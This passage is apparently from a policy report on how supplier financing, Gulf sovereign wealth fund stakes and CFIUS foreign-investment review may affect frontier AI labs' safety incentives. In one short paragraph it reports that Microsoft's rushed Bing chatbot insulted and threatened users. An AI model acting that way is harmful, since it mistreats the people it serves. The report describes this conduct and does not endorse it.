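OpenAI has less room for delay. Even if it could spread its reported chip and data centre commitments evenly over ten years, the annual payments would exceed its current annual revenue. It therefore needs fast growth or new investors to pay for what it has ordered. A delay that made investors doubt its growth could cost it far more than the lost sales.

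But these commitments may be less firm than they look. In late 2025, OpenAI talked about $1.4 trillion of computing. By February 2026, it told investors to expect about $600 billion by 2030. Suppliers would often rather renegotiate with a customer than push it into bankruptcy, especially if they own a stake in it.

### Why suppliers might accept a delay

A take-or-pay contract gives the supplier less reason to hurry the lab. Amazon receives its minimum payment whether Anthropic releases a model in March or June. With a delay, Amazon would lose some fees from selling Claude through its marketplace, and its shares might fall for a while. But it would lose much more if a disastrous release left Anthropic unable to pay for the remaining years of the contract.

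Guarantees have a similar effect. If OpenAI went bankrupt, Nvidia could lose its $30 billion investment, owe up to $105 billion in rent and lose one of its biggest customers. It would owe the same rent whether OpenAI failed because of a safety disaster or because its products sold too slowly. A guarantor should therefore want a lab to guard against catastrophes and to keep selling. The guarantee gives Nvidia a reason to oppose a delay only if the delay would put OpenAI's survival at risk.

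Suppliers have already shown some financial caution. Nvidia's planned share purchase fell from $100 billion to $30 billion, and its guarantee was less than half the reported figure. Nobody outside the talks knows how much of this was Nvidia's choice, and there is no sign that AI safety was a factor.

Suppliers also have ordinary reasons to lend to their customers. Frost and colleagues point out that a supplier can see how heavily a customer uses its products and how fast the customer is growing, which a bank can't easily observe. This could make suppliers more patient about a safety delay, because a cloud company that sees customers still using Claude heavily should be able to tell a postponed launch from a collapse in demand.

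Suppliers don't carry all of the risk, though. Lichtenberg reports that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of the debt behind data centres. Cape Fear Advisors note the Fed's warning that the largest technology companies "may absorb losses in the event of a future downturn". The other lenders would lose money too, and a supplier has less reason to be careful when it can pass more of the loss on to them.

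It is also hard to tell who would bear which losses. According to Quartz (2026), the BIS complained in a report that companies disclose the terms of circular deals poorly, and warned that borrowers might pledge the same asset more than once. Circular financing is also "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge", according to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026). That could affect safety indirectly, because a lab that can't tell how much customers really want may order too much computing, which is when take-or-pay contracts hurt most.

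### Would labs hurry anyway?

Labs might order just as much computing without any help from suppliers. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models the AI boom as a contest in which the winner takes most of the revenue. In the model, each company invests partly to take revenue from the others, so together they commit more capital than the technology's benefits to society would justify, even without circular financing.

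Alphabet's spending fits that explanation. The company can pay for Google DeepMind's chips without a chip maker's funding, yet it has taken on large fixed bills. Cape Fear Advisors found that Alphabet had $707.0 billion of supply, energy and content contracts, the largest such total among the seven companies. Some of the computing it is buying will go to customers like Anthropic, and some of the contracts have nothing to do with AI.

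Supplier finance can still do harm. In a race, a lab with access to cheap credit is likely to order more computing power, and its rivals may then feel they have to match it. Supplier finance probably matters most for labs that couldn't otherwise afford to keep up. OpenAI now fits that description better than Anthropic, which fitted it better in 2023 than it does today.

Settling whether supplier finance affects a lab's safety incentives would require comparing two similar labs that face the same competition, only one of which has supplier finance. No such pair exists, because Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all taken investment from Nvidia, and Google DeepMind differs from them in too many other ways.

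### The telecom suppliers of around 2000

Telecoms companies borrowed heavily in the late 1990s to build internet networks, partly from their equipment suppliers. Cisco lent to its customers and counted the sales as revenue, though repayment often depended on whether those customers survived. Many defaulted when the bubble burst, and Cisco wrote off hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025).

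Lucent's lending to Winstar is the most useful case for judging supplier pressure. In 1998 Lucent, then one of the largest makers of telephone equipment, agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young company building a wireless broadband network. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more. Winstar's trustee sued Lucent, and a bankruptcy court found that Lucent had used its power over Winstar to make the company buy equipment long before it needed to, so that Lucent could report higher sales. A federal appeals court upheld the main findings in 2009. Lucent had to return about $188 million, plus interest.

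Lucent's financing of Winstar shows that a supplier can use credit to hurry a customer, and that the customer may comply against its own interests. Lucent had the most influence because Winstar had few other ways to borrow. A lab that is short of cash and relies on one supplier for both chips and credit would be in a similar position. Anthropic has several competing suppliers and a lot of cash, so it is not in that position.

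According to 樊, the Fed thinks the pace of investment may soon exceed that of the 1990s telecom boom, but notes that strong cash flow reduced the big cloud companies' need to borrow, at least until this year. Suppliers' exposure, however, is much larger than it was then. Nvidia's guarantee for one campus is more than a hundred times what Cisco wrote off.

The telecom bust can't show how supplier finance affects safety. Neither Winstar nor Cisco's customers had a dangerous product to hold back, so none of them had to choose between paying a supplier and testing for longer. Lucent also pushed Winstar to buy equipment early rather than launch a service early. The nearest equivalent today would be a chip maker pressing a lab to accept chips ahead of schedule, which could speed up training without affecting when the lab releases a model.

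It is unclear how a similar bust would affect safety. Labs that ran out of money might cut their safety teams and release whatever they had, but they might also train fewer large models, which would give researchers and governments more time.

### Have suppliers asked labs to hurry or slow down?

There doesn't seem to be a public case of a chip maker or cloud company asking a frontier lab to release a model sooner, or to hold one back, because of its investment. The closest cases involve Microsoft, which was OpenAI's investor, supplier and customer. In one, Microsoft's head of AI reportedly complained that OpenAI was handing over technology too slowly, but the complaint was about Microsoft's access, not a public release.

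Microsoft also released a product of its own sooner than OpenAI wanted. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into its Bing search engine before training the model further. Microsoft launched the new Bing anyway, and the chatbot soon became notorious for insulting and threatening users. Microsoft's licence to the model let it launch without persuading OpenAI to hurry, and a licence holder with no shares could have done the same.

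Labs have sometimes acted against a supplier's interests after taking its money. In January 2026, two months after Nvidia promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, Dario Amodei used an appearance at Davos to attack the US government's decision to let Nvidia sell more advanced chips to China, comparing it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic had argued for strict export controls on safety and security grounds for years, and Nvidia had lobbied against them. Nvidia's investment didn't stop Anthropic from criticising a policy worth billions of dollars to Nvidia. But Nvidia needs Anthropic's orders, just as Anthropic needs Nvidia's chips, and criticising a supplier in public does a lab less harm than holding back a model for a quarter.

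## Sovereign wealth funds as shareholders

Sovereign wealth funds usually sell nothing to the labs they invest in, which makes them a useful test of whether shares alone bring influence. But the governments behind the funds have much else to offer. Abu Dhabi has bargained with Washington for chips, agreed to host a data centre for OpenAI and sought a version of ChatGPT that follows local rules. It is hard to tell whether owning shares helped with any of these.

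### The funds and their governments

Abu Dhabi's MGX holds stakes in more frontier labs than any other state-backed investor. According to the UAE Embassy, an AI council that the president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) set up in January 2024 created it. MGX's founding partners are Mubadala, a $385 billion sovereign wealth fund, and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs both MGX and G42.

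MGX invests outside money as well as state money. The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported on 1 July that MGX's first fund had closed at $49 billion, $4 billion above its target, and had already invested in 14 companies. Pension funds and other institutions from outside the UAE contributed. Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, thinks this makes MGX look more like a global asset manager than a traditional Gulf fund. The outside money probably limits the political use of MGX's shares, because a pension fund would object if MGX gave up profits to please Abu Dhabi. But outside investors in such funds rarely control individual decisions, and how much of each lab stake belongs to them isn't public.

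An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that MGX's stake in Anthropic had gained about $20 billion by the close of trading on 19 November (Varghese, 2026, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*). Anthropic was worth about $1.29 trillion at that day's closing price, so MGX must own at least 1.5% of the company. If the stake is close to that minimum and all of it carries votes, MGX has about 1% of the general vote.

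| Investor | State | Link to the government | Frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | UAE | The national security adviser chairs it | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar | State-owned | Anthropic, xAI |
| Humain | Saudi Arabia | The Public Investment Fund, which the crown prince chairs, backs it | xAI |
| GIC | Singapore | Manages the country's foreign reserves | Anthropic |
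| Temasek | Singapore | The finance ministry is its only shareholder | OpenAI, Anthropic |

The states behind these funds want different things. According to Dent's *Saudi AI Ambitions Create a U.S. Opening* (2026), a Washington Institute for Near East Policy paper, Saudi Arabia wants to own data centres, data and Arabic-language models without depending on any one foreign company. Humain, its state-backed AI company, works mostly with American partners, but Saudi companies have also signed deals with Chinese firms such as Tencent, which gives Riyadh an alternative if American labs turn it down.

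Singapore's funds mainly seem to want returns. GIC co-led Anthropic's May 2026 funding round (MoneyWeek, *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process*). In October, Anthropic opened an office in Singapore and signed an agreement with the government on AI safety and model evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*). Nothing public connects the agreement to GIC's shares. Britain's government isn't a known shareholder, but it signed its own memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025, so this kind of cooperation doesn't seem to require a stake.

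### Withholding the next round

An investor that has already paid for its shares can still refuse to buy more. There doesn't seem to be a documented case of a state fund threatening to do this to a frontier lab.

The best evidence that labs feel this pressure comes from Dario Amodei. In a leaked July 2025 message to staff, he wrote that the implicit promise of future investment could give Gulf states "some soft power" over Anthropic, according to *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025). He also worried that it might be hard to raise the largest sums "without agreeing to some of these other things", which probably meant arrangements such as data centres in the region. Amodei was predicting pressure rather than reporting a demand, but he had a reason to play the risk down, since he was explaining to his staff why Anthropic should take the money.

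### Money for chips and data centres

The UAE's trade of capital for chips is well documented, but that deal was with the US government. Nvidia needs US permission to sell its best chips to the Gulf. In October 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of several billion dollars' worth to the UAE, after the country made concrete plans to invest a matching amount in the US, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025).

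These first permits left out G42, though the agreement promised it 20% of the UAE's future chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. In November the department cleared 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips for G42 and Humain. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* notes that this came after Sheikh Tahnoon had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to the Trump family. The timing doesn't prove that the purchase influenced the decision.

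In July 2026 the US moved the UAE into a more trusted group of countries for export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives military reasons, including the UAE's support for the American operation against Iran. The rule also set up a system for approving individual buyers, so the UAE didn't get unlimited chips, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Dent thinks the UAE's promises to protect American technology and invest in the US were part of the exchange.

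None of these accounts describes buying shares in a lab as a condition for getting the chips. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reports that Sheikh Tahnoon and G42 executives had repeatedly gone to Washington to ask for chips themselves, so Abu Dhabi also didn't need a lab to lobby for it there.

Stargate UAE is the closest case involving a lab. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi with G42 and several American companies. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* paired the agreement with Emirati investment in Stargate, the company's US data centre programme.

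MGX already owned OpenAI shares by then, which may have helped. But OpenAI announced a similar project in Norway two months later, and no Norwegian state fund is known to own its shares. A site, electricity and a local partner seem to have been enough to attract that project.

The data centre could give Abu Dhabi more leverage than MGX's shares do. The government controls the site's power supply and permits, and could make it hard for OpenAI to keep operating there. OpenAI could manage without the first 200 megawatts, which are only 4% of the five gigawatts of Nvidia capacity it said it would use in 2026. The full gigawatt would be harder to replace.

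If OpenAI runs its best models in Abu Dhabi, it also has to protect their weights in one more place. The US has tried to reduce the security risk by allowing only approved American operators to run the chips. That does little to prevent physical attacks, and Iran has already struck data centres in the Gulf, according to Dent.

Saudi Arabia's relationship with xAI also combined shares with a data centre. In November 2025, xAI and Humain announced plans for a Saudi data centre of about 500 megawatts. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before xAI merged with SpaceX in February 2026, according to EnterpriseAM, a business newsletter. Humain was not yet a shareholder when xAI agreed to the data centre, so its shares did not secure the deal, although the two sides may have discussed the investment at the same time.

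### A ChatGPT for the Emirates

In February, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI was working with G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE's government that would suit the local dialect, political outlook and speech restrictions. One person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line.

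This is the closest thing to a documented product change for a state investor, because Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both the company working with OpenAI and one of OpenAI's shareholders. But governments have often obtained such changes from companies in which they own no shares. Albergotti notes that Facebook, Google and Apple have long censored content to operate in some countries. OpenAI also planned to adapt the standard version of ChatGPT to local laws and tell users when a restriction applied.

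OpenAI can make a national version of an existing model by training it further, which costs far less than building a new one, so Abu Dhabi wouldn't need much leverage to get it. Researchers have found that further training can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, but there is no sign that this happened here. There doesn't seem to be a similar documented case of Anthropic adapting Claude for a state investor.

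### Access to executives

Gulf officials have access to the people who run the labs. Sam Altman has regularly visited the UAE to raise money since 2023, and Abu Dhabi's AI university gave him its first honorary doctorate in September 2025. He and Elon Musk were on President Trump's Gulf tour in May 2025. Kurko reports that Anthropic was not represented.

Altman's visits began before MGX existed, so the prospect of investment was enough to get Abu Dhabi meetings with him. Buying shares may have made the contact more regular. MGX's board reviewed its investments in October 2026, but the published account is about revenue growth and possible stock market listings. There seems to be no public case of a state investor using such contact to ask a lab to shorten testing or release a model sooner.

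### Anthropic's change of position

Anthropic used to be more reluctant than OpenAI to take Gulf money. In early 2024, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its roughly 8% stake in Anthropic. Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, according to a CNBC report cited in The Block's *OpenAI rival Anthropic selling FTX stake* (2024).

Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) describes Anthropic as having ruled out the region's money altogether. That seems too broad, because a company owned by Mubadala bought a large part of FTX's stake in Anthropic, though Anthropic received nothing from that sale because FTX was the seller.

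By July 2025, Amodei wanted to raise money from the UAE and Qatar. He told staff that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest, and that without that money Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier. He accepted that this would enrich dictators. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle on which to run a business, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*.

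He also thought Anthropic couldn't fix the problem alone. If every lab refused Gulf money, none would fall behind, but rivals were already taking it. He said the investments would be narrow and "purely financial", to avoid giving the investors leverage.

The Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's September 2025 funding round. MGX co-led the February 2026 round, and both funds joined the May round, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. MGX bought more shares when Anthropic went public in November.

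Critics saw this as hypocrisy. Amodei had written in 2024 that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, partly to avoid being overpowered by authoritarian states. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* contrasts the memo with Anthropic's safety-first image. Biddle made a similar complaint about the May 2026 policy paper, which condemns Chinese censorship and repression without mentioning Abu Dhabi's stake.

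A reasonable defence of these investments is that sharing profits with an authoritarian government is different from giving it a powerful model or the chips to train one, and Amodei's 2024 argument was mainly about models and chips. But this defence depends on the investors staying passive, and Amodei himself doubted that they fully would. The terms of MGX's investments aren't public, so outsiders have to take Anthropic's word that they are purely financial.

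The argument that Anthropic needed Gulf money has also weakened. Anthropic was valued at $61.5 billion in March 2025, according to Fortune, and might have struggled to keep up without that money. By the time it went public, it could have done without MGX, because it had far more cash and investors had reportedly ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on sale.

There is no sign that Anthropic changed its rules for Gulf customers in return. In September 2025 it barred companies that are majority-controlled from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea (The Decoder, *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that a November 2026 update again ties access to where users live and who controls a company. These rules would block a Chinese-controlled company in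 Dubai, but not an Emirati state company.

Soft power might instead affect what Anthropic doesn't say. Its policy paper doesn't mention the UAE, but this is weak evidence of influence because the company had focused on China long before MGX invested. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had opposed chip exports to the Gulf before September 2025 and then stopped.

### How state funds behave as owners

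Research on state funds mostly covers listed companies in ordinary industries. The best-known finding comes from *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (2015) by Bernardo Bortolotti, Veljko Fotak and William Megginson, which compared about 1,000 share purchases by sovereign wealth funds with about 6,000 by private financial investors. For each purchase, the paper measured how far the company's share price moved beyond what the wider market's movement would predict.

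Three economists found that share prices rose when a state fund bought in, but by less than when a comparable private investor did. The gap was larger when a fund took a board seat, and when a fund under strict government control bought a bigger stake. Over the next three years, return on assets and sales growth also fell at the companies the state funds had chosen. The economists concluded that political influence makes companies less valuable.

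The discount may arise simply because state funds pick weaker companies. Bortolotti and his colleagues still found a discount after adjusting for differences between companies, but such adjustments can miss information that only investors have. Jason Kotter and Ugur Lel, in *Friends or Foes?* (2011), found that state funds tend to choose large companies in financial difficulty. They found little effect on growth, profits or governance afterwards, which suggests that the funds are mostly passive.

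Other studies have reached different conclusions. Kathryn Dewenter, Xi Han and Paul Malatesta (2010) studied 227 purchases by state funds and found signs that the fund had monitored or influenced the company in just over half of the cases. Nuno Fernandes (2014) found that companies with state funds among their shareholders were worth more than similar companies without them. Bortolotti and his colleagues instead compare state buyers with private ones, so both could be right if any large investor helps a company and a private one helps more.

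The 2015 study gives some reason to worry about MGX as an investor in frontier labs, since its chair is a senior security official. But no state fund is known to have a seat on a frontier lab's board, and their stakes are small. The research also measures profits, not safety. A government could push a lab to weaken its security without hurting its share price, or lower the price by pushing the lab to be more careful.

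### When a threat to leave would work

State funds have too few votes to matter at either Anthropic or OpenAI, so their main threat is to stop investing. The cost of that to a lab is roughly:

*cost of losing the fund = d × R*

Here *R* is the amount the lab is raising, and *d* is the discount that the remaining investors demand once the fund has left. OpenAI was seeking up to $30 billion in autumn 2026. If MGX had pulled out and the others had demanded a 5% lower price, OpenAI would have had to give up about $1.5 billion more in stock. The discount applies to the whole round, so even a fund that contributes little of the money can hurt the lab by leaving if other investors take its departure as a bad sign.

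MGX would also lose money by carrying out the threat. If it owned a hypothetical 2% of OpenAI, a 5% fall in a $1.25 trillion valuation would cost it $1.25 billion, so it would have to want the concession very badly.

Competition between funds usually keeps *d* small. Saudi Arabia and the UAE are competing to become the region's main AI hub, so one might be glad to replace the other as an investor. Competition helps less when the funds want the same thing. Every Gulf state would like more chips and data centres in the region, and a lab that refused on principle to support this might deter them all. It could still turn to Singapore's funds or American ones, which have no obvious interest in where the data centres go.

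Repeated fundraising makes the threat stronger. A lab that raises money only once can ignore the investor afterward, but a lab that expects to raise more every few months has to consider how refusing a request will affect future rounds. OpenAI is in the latter position. MGX made its fifth follow-on investment in the company in the March 2026 round, and in November OpenAI was still well short of its target for the next round. Anthropic is much less exposed now that it can sell shares on the stock market.

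MGX is also becoming a supplier of computing power. With its partners, it has bought Aligned Data Centers and committed another $5 billion to expanding it. In France, MGX plans to develop up to three gigawatts of capacity with Mistral and Bpifrance, and Mistral will get priority access. A lab that depended on MGX for computing power would find it harder to refuse a request than one that had only sold it shares, and going public wouldn't change that.

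## Foreign investment review and its limits

The US government can stop a foreign fund from buying shares in an American lab, or make the fund sell them afterwards. It does this through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that reviews foreign deals for national security risks. But CFIUS has little power over a small stake that brings no board seat, no technical information and no say in decisions. Most lab stakes held by foreign state funds seem to be of this kind. CFIUS has no power over the stakes of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, because those companies are American.

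### How a review works

The Treasury chairs CFIUS. The other regular members are the departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the US Trade Representative and the White House science office. The Director of National Intelligence and the Labor Department are nonvoting members. Some of these agencies work to attract investment, and others to protect secrets.

Usually the buyer and the company decide for themselves whether to file. A case can then go through four stages:

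1. The parties can start with a declaration, a short form. CFIUS has 30 days to clear the deal, ask for a full notice, open its own review or tell the parties that it can't decide.
2. A full notice starts a 45-day review. Parties can skip the declaration and begin here.
3. If CFIUS needs longer, it opens an investigation of up to 45 days, plus another 15 in extraordinary circumstances. A deal that would give a foreign government control goes to this stage unless CFIUS finds that it poses no threat.
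4. If CFIUS can't resolve its concerns, it can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide whether to block it or order a sale. The president must announce the decision.

A declaration to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is typically no longer than five pages, while a full notice adds three and a half to five months to a deal, according to the law firm Dechert's guide, *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). Once CFIUS clears a deal, it normally can't reopen the case unless the parties misled it or broke an agreement.

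CFIUS can also review deals that nobody filed, including completed ones. According to its annual report to Congress for 2025, CFIUS counted thousands of possible cases, looked into 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine.

The committee mostly deals with risks through mitigation agreements, which let a deal proceed on conditions. It was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions at the end of 2025, and its member agencies made 40 site visits that year. The conditions can bar an investor from technical information, limit its contact with the company's staff, or require it to get approval before buying more shares. They can go much further, as with the "golden share" that the US government took in U.S. Steel.

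A mitigation agreement with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) could better protect a lab's model weights from a foreign investor. But CFIUS can only address risks that come from the deal itself, so it couldn't use a fund's 2% stake as a reason to make the lab improve its security against everyone else.

When no agreement will work, the parties usually abandon the deal before it reaches the president. In 2025 they abandoned ten filed deals, seven of them after CFIUS found no workable conditions or the parties refused the ones it proposed. Presidents decided only nine of 2,263 notices between 2016 and 2025. The government can now enforce presidential orders in court. Dechert describes a February 2026 lawsuit, which the Justice Department called the first of its kind, to make the Chinese company Suirui sell Jupiter Systems.

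### Which stakes CFIUS can review

CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign buyer control of a US business. *Control*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines control as the power to decide important matters, such as a company's budget, major contracts, senior management appointments or policies on secret information.

Whether an investor has control depends less on the size of its stake than on the rights that come with it. In the regulation's examples, an investor with 7% of the votes has control if it can also terminate the company's significant contracts, but an investor with 13% and one of seven board seats doesn't if its other rights are ordinary protections for a minority shareholder. *Transactions that are covered control transactions*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, excludes a foreign investor with 10% or less of the votes from this test if it is solely a passive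 investor.

Since February 2020, CFIUS has also had power over some minority stakes that fall short of control. The company has to be a TID US business, meaning one that deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Covered investment*, the investment must also bring at least one of these rights:

- access to non-public technical information
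- a board seat, an observer seat or the right to nominate a director
- any involvement in important decisions about the critical technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting shares

There is no minimum stake for U.S. review of a foreign investment. The Code of Federal Regulations defines technical information narrowly, as what someone would need to design, develop, test or make a critical technology, or to understand how critical infrastructure works. The definition excludes financial information about a company's performance, as well as notice that the company has finished a prototype, if the notice contains no technical details.

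A buyer must file if it acquires at least 25% of the votes in a TID US business and a single foreign state holds at least 49% of the buyer's own votes, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Substantial interest*. If a general partner runs the buyer, only the state's share of the general partner counts toward the 49%, so the pension money in MGX's first fund wouldn't exempt the fund from filing.

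This rule would almost never apply to Anthropic. Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the general vote, so a fund would have to buy about half of them to reach 25%.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Mandatory declarations* also generally requires a filing if an investor gets control, or one of the rights listed above, and the company would need an export licence to send its critical technology to that investor. This can apply at any size of stake, so it matters a lot whether a lab's models are critical technology.

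### Do frontier labs hold critical technology?

A frontier lab is probably a TID US business because of its data alone. The rules cover identifiable health data on more than a million people, for example, and users tell ChatGPT and Claude a lot about their health. But holding such data doesn't by itself trigger the mandatory filing for critical technology.

CFIUS relies on export controls to decide which technologies are critical, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Critical technologies*. The US has twice tried to put export controls on AI models. A January 2025 rule created a control on model weights, but the Commerce Department told its officials not to enforce it, as Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* explains.

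The next attempt targeted only Anthropic. On 12 June 2026, the department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)). According to Cyber Security News, the order relied on a law about emerging technologies. CFIUS's definition of critical technology also cites that law, so the models probably counted as critical technology while the order was in force.

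The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic had closed its $65 billion funding round two weeks before the order, and it went public months after the order ended. CFIUS generally judges what counts as critical technology as of the date the parties sign, so the order probably didn't affect the state funds that bought shares in either sale.

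Labs may hold other kinds of critical technology, such as advanced chip designs. A lab could also become subject to new export controls at any time, so it is risky for foreign investors to assume they will never have to file.

### A 2% stake, test by test

Suppose a state-owned fund from Abu Dhabi buys 2% of a lab in non-voting shares. The fund receives the lab's financial accounts but has no other rights.

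The fund doesn't have control, because it has no votes and can't decide anything. Its stake isn't a covered investment either, because accounts are not technical information and the fund has no seat or role in decisions. The compulsory filing rules therefore don't apply, and CFIUS has no power to block the purchase. The result would be the same if the fund's shares carried votes. In one of the regulation's examples, a foreign investor passively buys 7% of the voting shares of a TID US business on the open market, and CFIUS can't review that purchase either.

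A detailed budget might be a harder case, since it could reveal the size of the next training run. But a rival can't build a model from a budget, so it would probably still count as financial information.

If the fund also gets an observer seat on the lab's board, CFIUS can review the deal, even though the fund still owns only 2% and can't vote at board meetings. The fund must file if the lab's critical technology would need a licence for export to the UAE. Otherwise filing is voluntary, but CFIUS can still open a case itself.

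In another of the regulation's examples, CFIUS can review an investment because it gives the foreign investor the right to be consulted about licensing a critical technology. If a Gulf fund had the right that Amazon once had, to advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues, CFIUS could probably review the fund's stake.

Suppose the fund and the lab agree to work together on a model. CFIUS can review the investment if it gives the fund access to the lab's training methods. But the fund's government could have a different company, which might own no shares in the lab, do the work under a separate contract. A contract to license technology isn't a covered control transaction on its own. Abu Dhabi could already split the work from the investment this way, since MGX invests in OpenAI while G42 works with OpenAI on data centres and a local ChatGPT. CFIUS might treat a shareholding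 and a contract as one deal if it thought the parties had split them to avoid a review, but export controls would be the more obvious way to regulate the contract.

| What the state fund gets | Control? | Covered investment? | Must it file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, no votes, accounts only | No | No | No |
| The same, plus an observer seat | No | Yes | Only if the lab's critical technology needs an export licence |
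| The same, plus technical work under the investment | Probably not | Yes | Only if the lab's critical technology needs an export licence |
| 2% and accounts, with technical work under a sister company's separate contract | No | Probably not | No, but export controls may apply |
| 25% of the votes and a board seat | Possibly | Yes, if it falls short of control | Yes, if a state holds 49% of the buyer |

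These tests do not cover the soft power that worried Dario Amodei. A promise of future money gives the fund no legal rights, so CFIUS has nothing to review.

CFIUS can't always review a foreign investor's purchase of more shares. If it has cleared a fund's 4% stake with a board observer seat, it can't review the purchase of another 5% that brings no new rights, as long as the fund stays short of control. MGX could invest in OpenAI round after round on the same terms without a new review.

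A foreign state can also invest through an American private equity fund. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, a foreign investor in such a fund can sit on its advisory board without triggering a review, provided it can't control the fund or get technical information, a board role or a say in the company's decisions. This supports Rostoum's concern about state money reaching AI companies through private equity, though such an investor would find it hard to influence a lab.

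### Rain and Cerebras

When CFIUS has authority over a deal, it can force a foreign investor to sell its stake. Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that the Biden administration had made Prosperity7, a venture fund belonging to the Saudi oil company Aramco, sell its shares in the AI chip start-up Rain Neuromorphics. Prosperity7 had led Rain's $25 million funding round in 2022. Sam Altman was an early investor in Rain, and OpenAI had signed a non-binding agreement in 2019 to spend $51 million on its chips.

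The rights Prosperity7 received were never made public, so it isn't clear which test gave CFIUS authority over the investment. The fund sold its shares after a confidential review, without a presidential order, and outsiders know about the case only because people told reporters.

Cerebras, which makes very large AI chips, filed to go public in September 2024 and disclosed that G42 had provided 83% of its revenue in 2023. G42 also owned a small stake and had agreed to buy another $335 million of shares. The two companies had filed a notice with CFIUS, but they then changed the agreement so that G42 would get only non-voting shares, and argued that CFIUS no longer had jurisdiction over the deal. The public offering still stalled, and Cerebras did not announce that it had CFIUS clearance until the end of March 2025.

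The change to non-voting shares suggests that the threat of a review can make an investor give up rights before CFIUS decides anything. The number of blocked deals may understate this effect, since investors who accept passive terms from the start don't appear in the statistics.

But CFIUS was reviewing G42's stake in Cerebras, which mattered less than its chip orders. Consistent with the dependence view, G42 could have hurt Cerebras far more by cancelling those orders than by voting its roughly 5% of the shares. CFIUS had no say over who bought the chips, which the Commerce Department regulated through export licences.

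### Has CFIUS reviewed a stake in a frontier lab?

There doesn't seem to be a publicly known case. The closest is Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022, which the Qatar Investment Authority and the Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal helped finance. President Biden said soon afterwards that Musk's ties to other countries were worth looking at, but nobody announced a review. Twitter, by then called X, merged with xAI in March 2025, so its foreign shareholders became shareholders in a frontier lab.

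If CFIUS had reviewed the funds' stakes in OpenAI or Anthropic, outsiders might never find out. The law requires it to keep confidential the information that parties submit, including the fact that they filed. Officials who leak it can face fines and imprisonment, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2020). Companies can disclose a review themselves, as Cerebras did, but a private lab rarely has a reason to.

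The Qatar Investment Authority first invested in Anthropic in September 2025. CFIUS's annual report lists no notices from Qatari investors that year and one declaration, which involved an American critical technology company. Unless that company was Anthropic, the fund probably didn't report the stake to CFIUS in 2025. It could have filed in 2026 or invested through a company based outside Qatar, but the simplest explanation is that it bought shares on passive terms and didn't need to file. The same method doesn't work for MGX, because UAE investors filed 18 notices and six declarations in 2025.

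### Faster reviews for some, delays for everyone

The Trump administration has tried to make investment easier for friendly countries and harder for China. Its America First Investment Policy, issued in February 2025, promised faster reviews to investors from allied and partner countries that "avoid partnering with United States foreign adversaries" (quoted in HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program*, 2026). The policy also welcomed passive investment from any country. A Gulf fund with a non-voting stake in a lab is therefore the kind of investor the administration says it wants.

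The main practical result is the Known Investor Program, under which a foreign investor would give CFIUS detailed information about itself before there was a deal to review. The Treasury announced the plan in May 2025, and CFIUS published answers to common questions in January 2026 and asked for comments in February (CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Gibson Dunn Discusses CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026)). Dechert says the program is still under development and warns that it won't guarantee approval or shorten the legal deadlines.

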